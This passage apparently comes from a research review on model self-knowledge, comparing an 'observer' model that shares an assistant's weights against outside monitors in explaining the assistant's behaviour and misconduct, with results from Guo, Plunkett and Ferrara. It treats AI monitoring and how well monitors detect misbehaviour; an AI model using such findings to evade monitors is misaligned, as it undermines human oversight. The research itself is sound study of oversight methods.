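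Training may also teach a model to give plausible answers. Half of the observer's first training stage used replies written under a hidden instruction, such as "talk like a pirate". The observer saw the reply without the instruction and had to explain the style. Anyone can do that by reading the reply, so this part of the training rewarded inference from text at least as much as self-knowledge.

### Telling access from plausible answers

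Few of these studies test a model on a kind of question that its training did not include. Guo and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single task, and Plunkett and colleagues changed the characters but kept the question. The observer's test is stronger, because its training included neither the tests nor direct examples of the misconduct in them. Other results are discouraging. The 2024 self-prediction training barely improved performance on a broader test of situational awareness, and models that Ferrara trained to name six injected states could rarely name others.

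Researchers can also change the model's behaviour without giving it new explanations. Guo and colleagues did this by adding nonsense exam questions and their answers to the training. The model then explained its behaviour correctly 90.5 per cent of the time on those questions and 79.8 per cent of the time on nonsense questions it had never seen, where its answers were close to random. A model without the nonsense training predicted this behaviour only at chance. Self-simulation can account for the result on unseen questions more easily than stored descriptions can, because the model had no earlier answers to describe.

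Training another model on the same examples tests whether the examples alone are enough to explain the changed model. Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the changed model's behaviour and explanations. The copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5 per cent of the time, while the changed model explained itself correctly about 88 per cent of the time. The comparison is demanding because both models started from the same weights.

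The observer's advantage over outside models trained on the same data looks larger but is harder to interpret. The observer scored 0.907, while the two outside models scored 0.684 and 0.647. However, the outside monitor without this training scored 0.828, so the two trained models were weak baselines. Training the stronger monitor on the same examples would give a better estimate of how much the observer gains from sharing the assistant's weights.

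In *Would this change your answer?*, however, the outsider did as well as the model itself, perhaps because a reply in an ordinary conversation is much harder to simulate than a single-letter answer to an exam question.
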